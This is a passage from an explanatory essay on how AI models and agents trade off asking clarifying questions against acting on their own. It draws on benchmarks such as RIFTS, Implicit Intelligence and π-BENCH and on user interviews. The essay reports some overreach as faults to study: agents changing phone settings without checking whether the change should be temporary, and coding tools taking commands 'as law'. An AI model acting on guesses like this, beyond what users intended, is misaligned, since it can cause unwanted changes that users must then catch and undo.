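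In the chatbot data, users clarified in 6% of their turns and models in 2%. Users made 15.6 times as many follow-up requests as models did, compared with 1.7 times as many when a person played the assistant. Models instead gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, while human assistants did so in 5%.

The human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their turns, so part of the gap in clarification may come from the role of assistant. But MultiWOZ users were mostly asking for well-defined services, which may have left less to clarify.

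Shaikh and colleagues then built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. They trained a model to predict how each user would continue, and used its predictions to decide whether the assistant should ask a clarifying question, follow up or do neither. For example, "I need to remove a heart" calls for clarification, but a request to convert one data type to another does not.

Seven models averaged 23.23%, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three options. They got 96.09% right on messages that needed no question, but only 2.22% on the others. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose to 54.48% when Shaikh and colleagues used a similar prediction model to tell it when to ask.

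Some of the benchmark's labels are debatable. "What causes tailbone pain?" counts as needing clarification, but many people would prefer a list of common causes to a question. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the finding that they rarely ask for clarification fits the more recent Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat.

One person interviewed by Sharma and colleagues complained that the coding tool Cursor "just takes your command as law". The most common complaint was context loss, which ten of the 16 interviewees mentioned. Several said they repeatedly restated the context or started again in a new chat. The sample is small, and 11 of the 16 came from technology companies and universities, so the proportion is weak evidence of how common the complaint is among all users.

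A question also has to help the task progress. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 40 people each solved puzzles with GPT-4.1. In each pair, the helper saw a target pattern of four pieces, and the worker had to build it from a set of 24. The model played the helper with half the participants and the worker with the rest. In half the pairs, the helper could also see the worker's progress.

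Pairs built the right pattern more often when the helper could see the work. Their accuracy did not improve over four puzzles, even though the same pieces came up each time. Earlier studies found that human pairs talk more to make up for a missing view. These pairs did not, and they clarified and corrected less often without the view.

When one participant asked "is that right?", the model replied that it couldn't see their progress and gave the next instruction. Another participant told the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees and had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle. Poelitz and colleagues count this as forgetting, although the model may have thought the correction applied only to the first puzzle. The model, GPT-4.1, is old, so newer ones may do better. The effect of the shared view is probably more lasting, because people can use it to catch mistakes that neither partner asks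 about.

### Looking instead of asking

An agent can often find the missing information itself. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested this with 205 simulated iPhone tasks. Agents could inspect the phone's settings and apps but could not ask the user anything.

In one task, a user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that they can each listen to a podcast with one earbud. The agent also has to switch to mono sound, correct a balance setting that favours one ear, and restart the podcast, which pauses when the sound mode changes. The user mentions none of this, but the agent can find it out by checking the settings.

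The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had passed, so this result doesn't mean that agents fail half of ordinary requests. They examined 156 partly successful runs and found that acting without first looking around was a common fault. Agents also changed settings without checking whether the change should be temporary.

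Scores improved only a little with the next models. Labelbox's *Implicit intelligence* (2026) later ranked 30 models on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 53.2%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 45.9%. Each score has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the difference between them may be due to chance.

More recent models vary widely on a related test. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a model has to infer what is happening from a body of text and, in one version, act on a problem that nobody has pointed out. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 80.1% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 only 22.0%, although Opus 5.5 was second best at recovering the facts. A model can evidently have the relevant information and still fail to identify the need to act.

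*π-BENCH* (2026) lets agents both look for information and ask the user for it. Its 100 tasks come from five simulated users, including a pharmacist and a trainee lawyer, each with 20 connected sessions. Every task starts with a short request that leaves out several of the user's needs, such as a file format agreed in an earlier session. The agent can meet a need without being told, ask a question that reveals it, or wait until the user has to state it.

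| Model | Met without being told | Drawn out by a question | Stated by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 63.2% | 10.5% | 26.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.6% | 11.2% | 28.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.8% | 12.3% | 30.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44.3% | 9.9% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.3% | 8.4% | 47.4% |

The other four models also drew out 8% to 12% of needs by asking. Depending on the model, agents asked about only 15% to 28% of the needs they did not meet unprompted and left the rest to the user.

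The benchmark's main measure, proactivity, is the share of needs that the agent met or asked about, averaged over tasks. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 67.0%. Kimi K2.5 scored only 43.1%, but once the user had spelled everything out, it satisfied 61.6% of the requirements for the finished work, close to GPT-5.4's 65.6%.

Earlier sessions helped agents avoid such explanations. On tasks that depended on previous ones, removing the earlier sessions lowered proactivity by an average of 9.5 points and the quality of the finished work by only 2.5. A test that grades only the final result would miss most of this loss because the user makes up for it.

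*π-BENCH* can't show how often an agent should ask. Its proactivity score doesn't penalize needless questions, and a simulated user doesn't get tired of answering them.

### More questions or fewer

One misunderstanding tends to lead to another, so asking a question before the first attempt could prevent several corrections later. In WildChat, Shaikh and colleagues found that a user's message had a 12% chance of being an attempt to fix a misunderstanding, and a 30% chance if the user's previous message had been one. Difficult requests could explain part of this increase, but Laban and colleagues' experiments, which compared the same tasks with and without an earlier conversation, also suggest that models build on their wrong guesses.

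Users can't easily restore context when they don't know the agent has lost it, as can happen after compaction. Only the agent can notice the gap.

However, a person may be supervising several agents at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource shared across all of a person's tasks, so a question about one task leaves less attention for the others. An agent can search for the answer first, but each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, so at some point asking becomes the better option.

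Badly timed questions disrupt people's work beyond the seconds it takes to answer them. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research showing that the timing of an interruption affects how well people work, and that they need time to recover from it. OpenAI also warns that frequent questions could lead users to approve everything automatically.

Some questions are also hard to answer. One user told Sharma and colleagues that they sometimes knew what they wanted but couldn't phrase it so that the model understood. An open question like "What would you like me to do?" doesn't help such a user, but a choice between two specific options might.

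The case for acting and the case for asking mostly concern different questions. An agent wastes the developer's attention if it asks whether amounts are in cents when it could find the answer in the project's history. But pushing to a live server on a guess risks a serious mistake to save a few seconds. The evidence that agents ask too rarely is strongest for needs they neither meet nor mention, as in *π-BENCH*, so it doesn't support asking more often about everything.

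### Between acting and asking

An agent can often reduce the harm from a wrong reading without stopping for an answer, by stating its assumption as it acts, for example "Pushing to the test server, as you approved earlier". If the developer meant the live server, they find out at once. Suppose this halves the loss from a wrong push to the test server, from 4 to 2. At 50% confidence, the expected loss is then 1, the same as for asking.

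The statement has to be easy to find. If it comes in the middle of a long report, the developer may miss it, and the cost of the mistake returns to 4. Stating an assumption also helps little when the harm is immediate. By the time the developer reads "Pushing to the live server", customers may already have received the wrong refunds.

The agent can also take the reversible step first. Code normally goes to a test server before release, so pushing it there is useful under either reading. The developer can then look at the result, much like the shared view in the puzzle study, and may spot a mistake that neither they nor the agent would have thought to ask about.

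If a question is necessary, the agent can keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the answer. It could write the refund code and run the tests while it waits to hear which server to use. It can also combine several small questions in one message, as the pump tutors did with instructions when they communicated by keyboard. Combining questions works less well if the first answer would change the others.

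The agent can make its question easier to answer by including its best guess. If it asks "Test server again?", the developer can confirm with one word or correct the name, just as a listener can when a speaker says "a man called Annegra?" in a questioning tone. For a release to the live server, the agent can prepare everything up to the final command, name the server and the version, and wait for a yes.
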